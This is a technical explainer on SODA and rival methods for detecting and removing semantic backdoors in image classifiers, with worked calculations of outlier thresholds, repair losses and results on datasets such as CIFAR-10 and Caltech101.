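Sun and colleagues illustrate both steps with a network trained on MNIST-M, a collection of handwritten digits on backgrounds cut from colour photographs. The backdoor makes the network classify an 8 on a blue background as a 3. It works on 98.3 per cent of such images, and the network classifies 98.2 per cent of clean images correctly. The table shows the correlation for each class and the average score for "3" on clean images of each of the other digits.

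| Digit | Correlation with the other classes | Average score for "3" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −1.37 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.45 | not used |
| 4 | 0.71 | −2.55 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −2.27 |
| 7 | 0.74 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 0.66 | −1.11 |

The median correlation is 0.68, and class 3 lies 0.23 below it. The median distance is 0.035, or 0.052 after multiplication by 1.4826. Dividing 0.23 by 0.052 gives class 3 an index of about 4.4. Scaling the mean distance, 0.053, in the same way gives an index of about 2.9. Class 3 is the only class with an index above 2 in either calculation, and it is the correct target.

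Class 8, the victim, has the second-lowest correlation. This may be a coincidence, but the attribution discards the sign, so lowered weights to "8" can look as unusual as raised weights to "3". The target should usually stand out more, because each training step on a blue 8 labelled "3" gives the target the whole increase and spreads the decrease over all the other classes. Class 8's index, calculated with the median and the constant, is only 1.5 here, but another backdoor could push both the target and the victim over the threshold.

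### Finding the victim

Once SODA has a target class, it runs clean images of every other class through the model and calculates each class's average target score. It identifies the class with an abnormally high average as the victim. Sun and colleagues reason that some ordinary features of the victim class, such as a car's wheels, also contribute to the target, so even a clean image of a car should have a higher frog score than expected.

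In the digit model, clean 8s have the highest average score for "3", at 1.67. The median of the nine averages is −1.11, so the distance is 2.78. Multiplying the median distance, 1.16, by the constant gives 1.72, so the index is only about 1.6. This is below the stated threshold of 2, so SODA should not have found a victim, but Sun and colleagues report that it flagged class 8.

The result depends on how the program calculates the typical distance. The table compares four versions, using the published numbers.

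| Typical distance | Class 3 as target | Class 8 as target | Class 8 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, with the constant | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Median, without the constant | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Mean, with the constant | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean, without the constant | 4.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

With the usual median, class 8 exceeds the threshold of 2 as the victim only if the program leaves out the constant. But leaving it out in the first step too would raise class 8 above 2 as a target, giving the model two suspected targets. With that threshold, only the mean without the constant reproduces both reported results. The program may still work differently, because the published correlations are rounded to two decimals and the index of 2.3 for class 8 as a target could really be below 2. The program might also pick the class with the highest score as the victim once it has found a target.

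The threshold of 2 therefore has no fixed statistical meaning. Using the median without the constant puts the cutoff at about 1.35 standard deviations. A defender who implements SODA from its published description could find the right target class in the digit model but miss the victim class, whose images SODA needs for the repair.

### Classes that look alike

A class can also have a high target score because it looks like the target. Digits 8, 5 and 2 have the highest scores for "3", and all three share curves with a 3. An 8 might have the highest score in a clean model too. Comparing these scores with those from the clean digit network would show how much the backdoor adds.

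Sun and colleagues address this problem with a filter that applies when several possible victims stand out. If two classes look alike, images of each class score high for the other. A backdoor should have this effect in only one direction. For example, relabelling green cars as frogs may raise the frog score of cars, but it does not raise the car score of frogs.

"Finding and Removing Semantic Backdoors by Reweighting Hidden Neurons" gives the example of "face" and "face easy", two categories in Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. One of the paper's networks has a backdoor that classifies kangaroos on grass as "face easy". Images of "face" would probably have a high "face easy" score even without the backdoor, so both "face" and "kangaroo" may look like victims. Because images of "face easy" also have a high "face" score, the filter removes the pair of face classes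 and leaves "kangaroo" as the victim.

The filter could fail when the real victim resembles the target. In other test networks, the attack causes certain cars to be classified as "truck", T-shirts as "pullover" and shirts as "coat". The two-way test could discard the true victim in these networks if a second class also stood out. The filter doesn't run when only one class stands out, but the result is less informative. Cars are probably the most truck-like class in any CIFAR-10 classifier, so a program that chose the most similar class would also get this answer right. Identifying cars as the victim of a "frog" backdoor is better evidence, because several animal classes should resemble frogs more than cars do.

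### How often would a clean model look suspicious?

Under a normal distribution, fewer than 5 per cent of ordinary values lie far enough from the median, in either direction, to have an index above the threshold of 2. Sun and colleagues write instead that a value with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95 per cent of being an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* goes further and describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95 per cent likely to contain a backdoor. That doesn't follow, because the program examines every class in the model and the probability also depends on how common backdoors are.

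Only low correlations count as suspicious, so the relevant chance for one ordinary class is 2.3 per cent. If the classes are independent and their correlations follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance that at least one of k classes falls below the cut is

1 − 0.977ᵏ

The table gives the result for the class counts in the SODA experiments, using the unrounded probability. The last column shows the cutoff that would keep the whole model's chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

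| Number of classes | Clean models flagged with a cut at 2 | Cut needed for 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10, digits, clothing) | 21% | 2.6 |
| 29 (sign-language alphabet) | 49% | 2.9 |
| 43 (traffic signs) | 63% | 3.0 |
| 101 (Caltech101) | 90% | 3.3 |

Suppose a company checks 1,000 ten-class models, of which 10 have a backdoor, and flags any model with an index above 2. Even if the test catches all 10, it would also flag about 204 of the 990 clean models, so fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged models would contain a backdoor.

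Leaving out the constant makes false alarms more likely. Under the same assumptions, a version without it would flag about 43 per cent of clean ten-class models if it used the mean, and about 60 per cent if it used the median.

The figures in the table are not estimates of SODA's real error rate. SODA passed all seven clean networks in the main experiments by Sun and colleagues, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the table were accurate. Either the program uses a stricter rule than the published one, or real correlations behave differently from independent normal values.

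There are good reasons to expect the second. The classes share neurons, and each class contributes to the average used to judge the others, so their correlations aren't independent. If clean networks rarely produce extreme values, false alarms will be less common than the table suggests. Other features could make them more common. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so when most values are high, a value can fall further below the median than it can rise above it. The program must also estimate the normal spread from as few as ten numbers, and if that estimate is too small, an ordinary class will look extreme.

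Some classes may also be unusual for harmless reasons. When Berta and colleagues showed clean models images of unrelated objects, the models assigned far more of them to some classes than to others. This shows that classes in a clean model can behave very differently, though the experiment didn't measure SODA's correlations. A defender with the training data could learn what is normal by training several clean models on the same task and recording their lowest correlations, but SODA's defender doesn't have that data.

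Thresholds vary among other detectors that use this kind of index. *NeuronInspect* (2019), which looks for backdoors in maps of the image regions that influence each class, also uses a threshold of 2 but counts only unusually low values. Its individual measures sometimes pointed to the wrong target, so the method combines three of them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses a threshold of 7 for a method that examines every pair of classes. A ten-class model has 90 ordered pairs, and under the idealised assumptions above, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag 87 per cent of clean models. The higher threshold therefore makes sense for that method, and defenders have to choose a threshold for each method and model.

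### Why SODA assumes one abnormal class

Sun and colleagues consider backdoors with one victim class and one target class because these are easy to create with a natural feature and earlier work had found them hard for existing defences to detect. This case also suits their outlier test, which needs a majority of normal classes to compare with the suspicious one.

Several abnormal classes can hide one another, a problem known as masking. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that a test for a single outlier may find none when there are several.

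Suppose an attacker adds more backdoors in the digit example, and each one lowers another class's correlation to 0.45, starting with the classes that are already lowest. With the mean and the constant, the index is about 2.3 when two classes are abnormal and 1.8 when three are, so the program misses all three. The median version still works with four abnormal classes, where the index is about 3.1. With five out of ten, the median drops to 0.57 and the index falls to 0.7. In a real network, the other correlations would change too, because the average used for comparison would include the altered classes.

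If every class has a backdoor, no class may stand out from the rest. The method in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* missed some backdoor pairs in a patch attack of this kind, although its threshold of 7 caught all the pairs in most other attacks. Berta and colleagues identified the same weakness in SODA and confirmed it by poisoning all ten classes in CIFAR-10 models.

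The victim step has a similar limitation. If an attacker relabelled green objects from many classes as frogs, many classes might have a raised frog score and none would stand out from the rest. SODA could still find the target class, but it would have little evidence for identifying a single victim class.

### Which layer to examine

SODA normally analyses the last dense layer, but it can also use neurons in other layers. Sun and colleagues tested it at four depths in three ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had the green-car backdoor, one classified cars in front of vertically striped walls as trucks, and one had no backdoor.

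| Layer | Green cars to "frog" | Striped walls to "truck" | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | found, 51 s | found, 52 s | no alarm, 28 s |
| Deep | found, 96 s | found, 93 s | no alarm, 72 s |
| Middle | found, 8,200 s | missed, 8,147 s | no alarm, 8,160 s |
| Shallow | missed, 34,963 s | missed, 35,100 s | no alarm, 35,149 s |

Analysing the middle layer took more than two hours and found only one of the two backdoors, while analysing the shallow layer took almost ten hours and found neither. Most of the extra time comes from the larger number of neurons, since the program alters each one separately. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to what the layers represent. Early neurons respond to simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, which have little direct influence on the prediction. Later neurons respond to more complex features that affect it more directly.

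A green-sensitive neuron in an early layer might contribute to recognizing frogs, grass and green cars. The backdoor depends on how later layers combine green with car features, and altering one early neuron at a time may not reveal that combination.

The last layer's attributions are probably just the sizes of stored weights, but the deep layer's are not. Analyzing the deep layer still identified the same victim and target classes as the last layer in both backdoored networks, which suggests that the abnormal pattern isn't limited to the output weights. However, the evidence covers only two backdoors in one architecture, and the deep layer took nearly twice the computing time without giving better answers.

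## How does reweighting neurons remove the backdoor, and how does it differ from pruning?

Once SODA has identified the target class and the victim class, it alters clean images of the victim class until the model assigns them to the target class. It then retrains the weights of the responsible neurons on these images, with their correct labels, and on ordinary clean data. This keeps all the neurons in the network, whereas pruning deletes suspicious neurons along with any useful function they served.

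### Making images that set off the backdoor

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. To make a reconstructed sample, SODA holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The program starts from a random clean image of a car, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the frog score, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Sun and colleagues write the aim as finding an image i that maximises

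f(i) − λ · ‖i‖²

where f(i) is the class score for the target, ‖i‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ determines how much that sum counts. In the experiments λ is 0.9.

The program takes up to 2,000 steps but stops as soon as the model's probability for "frog" passes a chosen threshold. If the probability never does, the program keeps the final image anyway, so a reconstructed sample doesn't always fool the model. Sun and colleagues made 100 samples for most networks, but fewer for the two backdoored Caltech101 networks because the victim classes had too few clean photographs. Caltech101 categories have 40 to 800 images, so 5 per cent of a category is only 2 to 40.

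This adapts an earlier technique for visualising what a network associates with a class. That technique starts from a random image, so for "frog" it would tend to produce features of frogs in general. In a model with the green-car backdoor, a clean car already has the wheels that contribute to "frog" and lacks only the green. Sun and colleagues expect the optimisation to add the green, producing an image that combines features of the victim class with the trigger. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because ordinary frog features also raise the frog score.

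SODA alters each photograph separately, so the added green could follow the outline of each car, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a single fixed pattern. SODA can do this only because the detection stage has already identified the two classes.

The penalties differ too. Neural Cleanse penalises the size of the change, while SODA penalises the size of the pixel values in the whole image, so SODA's formula doesn't keep the result close to the original car. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. If a typical value is 0.5, the squares add up to 768 and the penalty is about 691, far more than any plausible class score. If the program follows the formula exactly, fading the photograph improves the objective much more than making it look like a frog. Stopping early limits this effect, and the program may also scale the pixels or the penalty in a way the formula doesn't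 show.

### Why clean images alone may not be enough

Skipping the reconstruction and only training further on clean data may not remove the backdoor, because a training step changes a last-layer weight in proportion to the value of the neuron it comes from. If a "green" neuron is 0 on every clean image, training on those images leaves its outgoing weights unchanged. If the neuron uses ReLU and its input is well below zero, the weights leading into it don't change either, because small changes to them would still produce 0. The backdoor then survives unless changes elsewhere in the network activate the neuron.

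A reconstructed car that activates the neuron avoids this problem. Each training step on this image, labelled "car", raises the neuron's weight to "car" and lowers its weight to "frog", which reverses the effect of the attacker's mislabelled cars.

The reconstructed image therefore only has to activate the neurons a real green car would activate, even if it doesn't look like a green car to a person.

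### The repair loss

For CIFAR-10, the repair uses 2,500 clean images, equal to 5 per cent of the training set, and 100 reconstructed ones. A reconstructed image keeps the label of the photograph it came from, so an altered car still counts as a car. The program then minimises

L = L₁ − α · L₂

Both terms are cross-entropies. For one image, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a particular label. L₁ covers the clean and reconstructed images and uses their correct labels. L₂ covers only the reconstructed images and uses the target class, "frog". L₂ increases as the model assigns a lower probability to "frog" for these images, and because L₂ is subtracted, this lowers the total loss. The number α sets the weight of L₂.

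The table works through one reconstructed car before and after a repair, with an illustrative α of 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "car" | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "frog" | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| L₁ = −ln p(car) | 3.91 | 0.11 |
| L₂ = −ln p(frog) | 0.03 | 4.61 |
| L = L₁ − 0.1 × L₂ | 3.91 | −0.36 |

Almost all of the initial loss comes from L₁, as does almost all of the initial downward push on the frog score, measured by the slope of each term. Before the repair, L₁ contributes 0.97 to this push and the second term adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.97), or 0.003. After the repair, L₁ contributes only 0.01 and the second term 0.099. The second term therefore has very little effect while the backdoor is strong. It mainly widens the margin between "car" and "frog" once the model already classifies the image correctly.

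That widening can continue indefinitely because −αL₂ has no lower bound. Cross-entropy for the correct label cannot fall below zero, but L₂ grows without limit as the frog probability approaches zero. With α at 0.1, every tenfold drop in the frog probability lowers the loss by another 0.23, even a drop from one in a million to one in ten million, which makes no practical difference to the prediction. The program may therefore keep lowering the responsible neurons' weights to "frog", even though some of those neurons help the model recognise real frogs.

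Two things counteract this. The clean data includes frogs, and L₁ rises if the model starts to misclassify them. Sun and colleagues also stop after about five epochs, or passes through the training data.

If α is above 1, training can lower the total loss by replacing one wrong answer with another. Suppose a change to the weights makes the model call the altered car a truck, which cuts the probabilities of both "car" and "frog" to a tenth of what they were. L₁ and L₂ then both rise by 2.3, so the total loss falls if α is above 1. The same change raises the total loss if α is below 1, so training discourages it.

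Averaging the terms over different numbers of images can have the same effect as a large α. If the program averages L₁ over all 2,600 images but L₂ over only the 100 reconstructed ones, each reconstructed image counts 26 times as much in L₂ as in L₁. An α of 0.1 then acts like 2.6 on those images. The published formula doesn't specify the averaging, so anyone implementing SODA from it would have to choose the averaging and α together.

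The procedure worked in the digit network, where the backdoor made the model classify an 8 on a blue background as a 3. Sun and colleagues reconstructed 100 samples from clean 8s and trained for five epochs. The attack success rate fell from 98.3 per cent to 0, while accuracy on clean images fell from 98.2 to 97.5 per cent.

### Which weights can change

SODA updates only the weights on paths through the responsible neurons. Sun and colleagues define the trainable weights more narrowly, as those connected to the responsible neurons. Read literally, "paths through" could include most of the network, because in a stack of dense layers every earlier weight lies on some path to every later neuron.

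In a ten-class ResNet18, each neuron in the last hidden layer has ten outgoing weights. If 20 neurons are responsible for the backdoor, the repair can change 200 of the 5,120 output weights, as well as the weights leading into those 20 neurons. Everything else stays fixed. This restriction is meant to preserve correct behaviour, and it limits how much the network can memorise the peculiarities of a small clean dataset.

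Reweighting can also affect classes other than the victim class. A responsible neuron may be active on images of several classes, and changing a weight from that neuron affects the scores of all those images. The program needs the clean data to detect when an adjustment causes harm elsewhere.

### What deletion loses

A network with three neurons shows the difference between reweighting and pruning. Suppose each neuron is either 0 or 1 and has the following weights.

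| Neuron | Weight to "frog" | Weight to "car" | Weight to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An ordinary car activates only the wheel neuron, so it scores 3 for "car" and 2 for "frog". A green car activates the wheel and green neurons, which raises its "frog" score to 4 and leaves its "car" score at 3, so the network misclassifies it as a frog. A real frog activates the green and eyes neurons, and the network correctly classifies it as a frog, with a score of 4 for "frog" and 3 for "bird".

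Deleting the green neuron corrects the green car's label by lowering its "frog" score to 2. But it also lowers the real frog's "frog" score to 2, so the network misclassifies the frog as a bird. Raising the green neuron's weight to "car" from 0 to 2 corrects the green car's label without changing the real frog's. The green car now scores 5 for "car" and 4 for "frog", while the real frog scores only 2 for "car".

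Gradient descent wouldn't make exactly this change. It would also lower the green neuron's weight to "frog", and training on clean frogs would have to raise that weight again if the model began to classify them as birds. Still, reweighting allows a solution that pruning doesn't, because pruning a neuron removes its contribution to every class.

### Other ways to act on neurons

There are several alternatives to reweighting neurons. Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) delete neurons. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) limits how active each neuron can become. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) resets the weights of suspicious classes and retrains the network. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a trigger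 changes the last hidden layer and trains the network to give the right answer despite that change.

The table compares these methods with SODA and its forerunner CARE.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the method changes | Tested on natural triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Clean data; the victim and target classes, which its detection stage supplies | Weights of the responsible neurons | Yes |
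| CARE | Test data, the target class and a known or reconstructed trigger | Weights of the top 10 per cent of neurons | No |
| Fine-pruning | Clean data | Deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data, then retrains | Yes, green cars |
| ANP | Clean data | Deletes neurons that are sensitive to disturbance | Yes |
| UNIT | Clean data and an acceptable loss of accuracy | Caps the activity of every neuron | No |
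| Unlearning and relearning | Clean data | Resets some output weights, then retrains the whole network | Yes, green cars |
| Reconstructed internal change | Clean data | Retrains the network against an estimated shift in the last hidden layer | No |

SODA needs more information about the attack than most of these methods, and its repair depends on the detection stage finding the right pair of classes. If detection picked the wrong victim class, the repair would start from the wrong photographs. UNIT and the two pruning methods don't involve a target class, so a defender can apply them to any suspicious model.

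### CARE's search over weights

CARE also changes the weights of selected neurons, but it finds the new values without gradients. For backdoors, Sun and colleagues applied it only to the dense layers, because convolutional layers mostly extract local features such as edges and textures.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each particle is one complete set of candidate weights for the chosen neurons. In every round, a particle with position x and velocity v moves according to

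v ← ωv + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

where p is the best position that this particle has found and g is the best that any particle has found. The number ω keeps some of the previous motion, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. In the experiments ω is 0.8, and the random numbers lie between 0 and 0.41.

"Best" means the lowest value of

(1 − w) × misbehaviour + w × (1 − accuracy)

where w sets the importance of accuracy. For a backdoor, misbehaviour is the attack success rate. With w at 0.1, a network with a success rate of 98 per cent and an accuracy of 99 per cent scores 0.883. A repaired version with a success rate of 1 per cent and an accuracy of 98 per cent scores 0.011, so the search strongly prefers it.

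CARE's particle swarm can optimize success rate and accuracy directly, which gradient descent cannot do. Both measures count predictions, and a tiny change to a weight usually alters no prediction, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. SODA uses cross-entropy, which changes smoothly and gives gradient descent a direction at every step. CARE has to test many candidates instead, and with 20 particles and up to 100 rounds, it may evaluate 2,000 versions of the network.

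The published description starts every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. The differences p − x and g − x are then also zero, so by the formula no particle would ever move. A working program must scatter the particles in some way that the description leaves out.

Sun and colleagues tested CARE's backdoor repair on three networks that recognised traffic signs, digits or clothing. The trigger in each was a white 4-by-4-pixel square. They assumed the defender didn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed it with the technique from Neural Cleanse. The repair reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 98 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and no network's accuracy fell by as much as one percentage point.

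However, they measured that success rate with the reconstructed trigger, which the defender would also use to guide the search. Stamping the attacker's original square on the images would be a more independent test. The approach also doesn't transfer directly to green cars, because there is no small patch for Neural Cleanse to recover. SODA's reconstruction stage handles this case.

### Deleting dormant or sensitive neurons

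Fine-pruning, as Iwahana and colleagues describe it, treats neurons that are inactive on clean data as backdoor neurons. This suits a green-car backdoor less well than a white square that never appears in ordinary photographs. The green-car backdoor depends on a combination of features whose neurons are already active on clean data, since frogs activate neurons for green and ordinary cars activate neurons for wheels.

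ANP prunes the neurons that are most sensitive to adversarial noise, meaning disturbances chosen to harm the model's predictions. It measures this sensitivity on clean images. Because ANP selects neurons by their sensitivity, it can prune neurons that are active on clean data.

Min and colleagues tested both methods on a CIFAR-10 network that classified every green car in the test as a frog. The defender had only 500 clean images, or 1 per cent of the training set.

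| Defence | Attack success rate afterwards | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none |
| Fine-pruning | 60% | −1.25 |
| ANP | 60% | −0.20 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 0% | −4.98 |
| Feature shift tuning | 20% | 0.00 |
| Unlearning and relearning | 0% | −0.23 |

Reconstructive neuron pruning chooses which neurons to delete using unlearning, which Min and colleagues' method also uses. Its result shows that pruning can remove a semantic backdoor, though here it lowered accuracy by five points. Feature shift tuning retrains the network while moving its output weights away from their original values.

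The attack success rates are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests that the test used only five green cars. If so, the difference between 0 and 20 per cent is one photograph. Even if a defence stopped the attack on all five, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The results are enough to distinguish methods that stopped the attack on two cars from those that stopped it on all five, but not to rank the better methods.

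Sun and colleagues, who developed SODA, also tested ANP on natural triggers and report very uneven results. ANP removed the backdoor from six of 14 networks and had no effect on five. On green cars, it lowered the attack's success rate by 86 percentage points in a ResNet18 but by only 29 points in the larger ResNet50. In one network that recognised sign-language letters, it nearly eliminated the backdoor but reduced accuracy by almost 19 points.

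Pruning results also vary for patch triggers. After fine-pruning, the patch attack BadNets on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in experiments by Min and colleagues, 4 per cent in those by Cheng and colleagues, and 100 per cent in those by Iwahana and colleagues. All three groups used an 18-layer residual network, but with different settings and amounts of clean data. Cheng and colleagues argue that a defender has to choose the amount of pruning case by case, because too little leaves the backdoor in place and too much harms the model. A defender without trigger images can measure the harm on clean data but cannot directly check whether the backdoor is gone.

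Another pruning method, channel Lipschitzness pruning, uses large weights to estimate which neurons a trigger affects most. It is a useful comparison for SODA because SODA's attribution in the last layer should equal the size of a weight. Iwahana and colleagues applied the pruning method to six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 10 points in five of them. In the sixth, whose backdoor was triggered by slight warping, accuracy fell from 93 to 10 per cent and the attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent, which means the pruned network assigned practically every image to the target class. SODA may also select neurons that the model needs, but it can adjust them during retraining while measuring the effect on clean images.

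### Capping unusual activity

Cheng and colleagues object to pruning because some attacks place the backdoor in neurons that also process normal features. They call these hybrid neurons. Deleting one harms the model, and keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. UNIT keeps the neuron but limits its value. If σ is the limit, the new value is

min(x, σ)

so a neuron with a limit of 3 still outputs 2 when its original value is 2, but outputs 3 when its original value is 8.

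The method follows from an experiment on CIFAR-10 networks with added triggers. Cheng and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons in one layer that mattered most for poisoned images, then compared those neurons' activity on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. In the backdoored networks, the neurons were much more active on the poisoned images. In a clean network, their activity was similar on both sets.

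UNIT sets a separate limit for every neuron, in these steps:

1. Use four fifths of the clean data for optimisation and hold back one fifth to check accuracy.
2. Set each neuron's initial limit to its average value plus four standard deviations.
3. Adjust the limits by gradient descent to keep the cross-entropy low while reducing the sum of the limits.
4. If accuracy on the held-back images falls by more than 2 points, halve the pressure to reduce the limits. Otherwise, double it.
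5. After about 50 rounds, use the tightest limits that met the accuracy requirement.

Setting every neuron's limit by the same rule works less well than setting limits individually. For one advanced attack, limits of 3.5 standard deviations above the average left the attack with a 20 per cent success rate and the model with 90 per cent accuracy. Limits of 1.5 standard deviations reduced the success rate to 4 per cent, but accuracy fell to 40 per cent. With individual limits, UNIT also reduced the success rate to 4 per cent, with accuracy at 91.6 per cent.

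Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT lowered the average attack success rate from 98.4 to 3.2 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for fine-pruning and 27.3 per cent for ANP. It also lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 91.8 per cent. On clean models, UNIT reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points, so a defender who uses it without first detecting a backdoor accepts a moderate loss of accuracy.

All 14 attacks alter the input. In the three-neuron example, capping would not remove the backdoor, because the green neuron is 1 on both a green car and a real frog. Any cap low enough to affect green cars would also affect frogs. A real semantic backdoor may be easier to cap, since Sun and colleagues found that some neurons stood out only on images with the trigger. But Cheng and colleagues found that UNIT did slightly worse than ANP against the warping attack. They attribute this to triggers that resemble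 natural features, which make poisoned activity harder to distinguish from clean activity.

### Unlearning and relearning

To find suspicious neurons, Min and colleagues train the network to increase its loss on clean images, stopping when accuracy on those images falls below 20 per cent. They then compare the output weights with their original values. They hypothesize that weights connected with a backdoor change the most.

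The neurons in this method are the output units, one for each class, so the method is much coarser than SODA's search through 512 hidden neurons. In a CIFAR-10 example with a faint image blended into the input, the measured changes for classes 0 and 6 were 23.20 and 12.43, both above the threshold of 3.5. Class 0 was the target, but the search flagged class 6, "frog", unnecessarily, since it had no special role in the attack.

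The program restores the original weights and then replaces those of the flagged classes with small random numbers. Each class has 512 weights and one constant, so this resets 1,026 numbers. Relearning on clean data then minimises

cross-entropy + α · cos(w, w₀)

for a flagged class with new weights w and original weights w₀. The cosine compares the directions of the two lists. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For several flagged classes, the program adds up the cosines.

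This penalty pushes the weights away from the old solution, much as SODA's −αL₂ term pushes predictions away from the target. But the reward for moving away is limited because a cosine cannot fall below −1. With the α of 0.7 that Min and colleagues used for this kind of network, the penalty for each class can subtract at most 0.7 from the cross-entropy loss.

If the weights were exactly opposite to the original ones, every feature that had supported a class would count against it. The network would have to change its features to keep recognising the class, so Min and colleagues retrain all its layers. In the blended-image example, the attack's success rate fell from 99.92 to 28.09 per cent within three epochs and to 0.49 per cent by the eighth. By then, test accuracy had fallen from 93.47 to 90.43 per cent.

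The method reached 0 per cent on green cars without the defender knowing either class. Min and colleagues compared their method with five other defences but not with SODA, so the experiment doesn't show which works better on the same network. Their method became less reliable against some attacks when the defender had only 50 or 100 clean images. They suggest that too little data makes it harder to identify the backdoor neurons during unlearning.

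### Reconstructing the change inside the network

SODA reconstructs whole images to activate the neurons behind the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues instead estimate the trigger-activated change, which is each neuron's value on an image with the trigger minus its value on the same image without it. They estimate this difference because a defender who has no trigger images can't measure it.

For each class k, they find the smallest shift s in the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every available clean image to k. If h is the list of neuron values for one image and w_k and w_j are the weights to classes k and j, the shift has to satisfy

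(w_k − w_j) · (h + s) ≥ 0

for every image and every other class j. Among all such shifts, the program chooses the one with the smallest length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This problem has a single optimum whenever a solution exists, and standard software can find it. A class that needs an unusually short shift is the suspected target.

The repair then trains on each clean image twice, once with its ordinary neuron values h and once with the shifted values h + s. Both versions keep the correct label, and β sets the weight of the shifted one. This trains the network to give the right answer even when its last hidden layer changes as though a trigger were present. Both terms are ordinary cross-entropies, which can't go below zero, so this loss has a lower bound, unlike SODA's formula.

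In the three-neuron network, the smallest shift that makes "frog" equal to "car" for a single ordinary car raises the green and eyes neurons by 0.22 each and lowers the wheel neuron by 0.11. A real green car differs from the ordinary one only in the green neuron. The estimated shift includes the trigger, but it raises the eyes neuron, a genuine feature of frogs, by the same amount because the two neurons have equal weights to "frog". If poisoning had given the green neuron a larger weight, the estimate would be closer to the real change.

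Iwahana and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the true changes for the attacks they studied. With 5 per cent of the training data, their repair lowered the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7 to 2.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from 93.7 to 92.2 per cent. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that doesn't try to identify backdoor neurons, did slightly better on the same networks, with an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent and an accuracy of 92.9 per cent. On traffic signs, however, FT-SAM left an average attack success rate of 34 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the repair using the reconstructed shift.

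All six attacks add a trigger to the image, and in the tests that trigger makes the model classify images of every other class as the target. Requiring one shift to work for all clean images makes sense under those conditions. A green-car backdoor affects only cars, so a shift that met the same requirement would also have to turn ships and dogs into frogs. A defender who knew the victim class could calculate the shift from clean car images alone, which would combine SODA's detection stage with this repair. Iwahana and colleagues did not test that combination.

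## What did the authors' own experiments show?

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues used SODA to analyse the last dense layer of 14 networks with a semantic backdoor and seven clean ones. They report that it identified the right victim and target classes in all 14 attacked networks and raised no alarm on the clean ones. The repair reduced the attack success rate to zero in every attacked network and lowered accuracy by an average of two percentage points. None of the ten rival methods did as well overall, although a few beat SODA on individual networks. Some of the results rest on very few images. For example, the green-car repairs seem to have been tested on only seven green cars.

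### Twenty-one networks

For each of six image collections, Sun and colleagues trained two networks with different semantic backdoors and one clean network. They repeated this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet18, bringing the total to 21 networks.

| Images | Network | First backdoor | Second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ResNet18 and ResNet50 | Green car to "frog" | Car by a vertically striped wall to "truck" |
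| Traffic signs, 43 classes | VGG11 | "Turn left" on a dark background to "20 km/h limit" | "Keep left" on a dark background to "end of speed limit" |
| Clothing, 10 classes | MobileNetV2 | T-shirt with horizontal stripes to "pullover" | Plaid shirt to "coat" |
| Digits, 10 classes | DenseNet | 8 on a blue background to "3" | 2 on a black background to "3" |
| Sign-language alphabet, 29 classes | MobileNet | A in good light to "E" | Z in poor light to "L" |
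| Caltech101, 101 classes | ShuffleNetV2 | Black-and-white brain to "Garfield" | Kangaroo on grass to "face easy" |

For each attack, the authors chose the trigger by hand and the target class at random. The backdoors worked on 83 to 100 per cent of the images with the trigger, averaging 97.2 per cent.

The experiments test varied triggers, including the colour of an object, the pattern on it, the background and the lighting of the whole picture. But a person can easily name all of these features. Sun and colleagues expect SODA to work equally well on features that people can't interpret, but they left that test to later work.

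SODA's experiments are broad by the standards of the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most used three datasets and one to three types of network. They also found that defences often fail on harder data. In their own experiments, several methods that worked on handwritten digits failed on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images. SODA was tested on at most 101 classes, and only on convolutional networks.

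### Detection

SODA correctly identified the victim and target classes in all 14 attacked networks. Detection took between 3 and 179 seconds per network on a machine with one graphics processor. The 101-class networks took longest.

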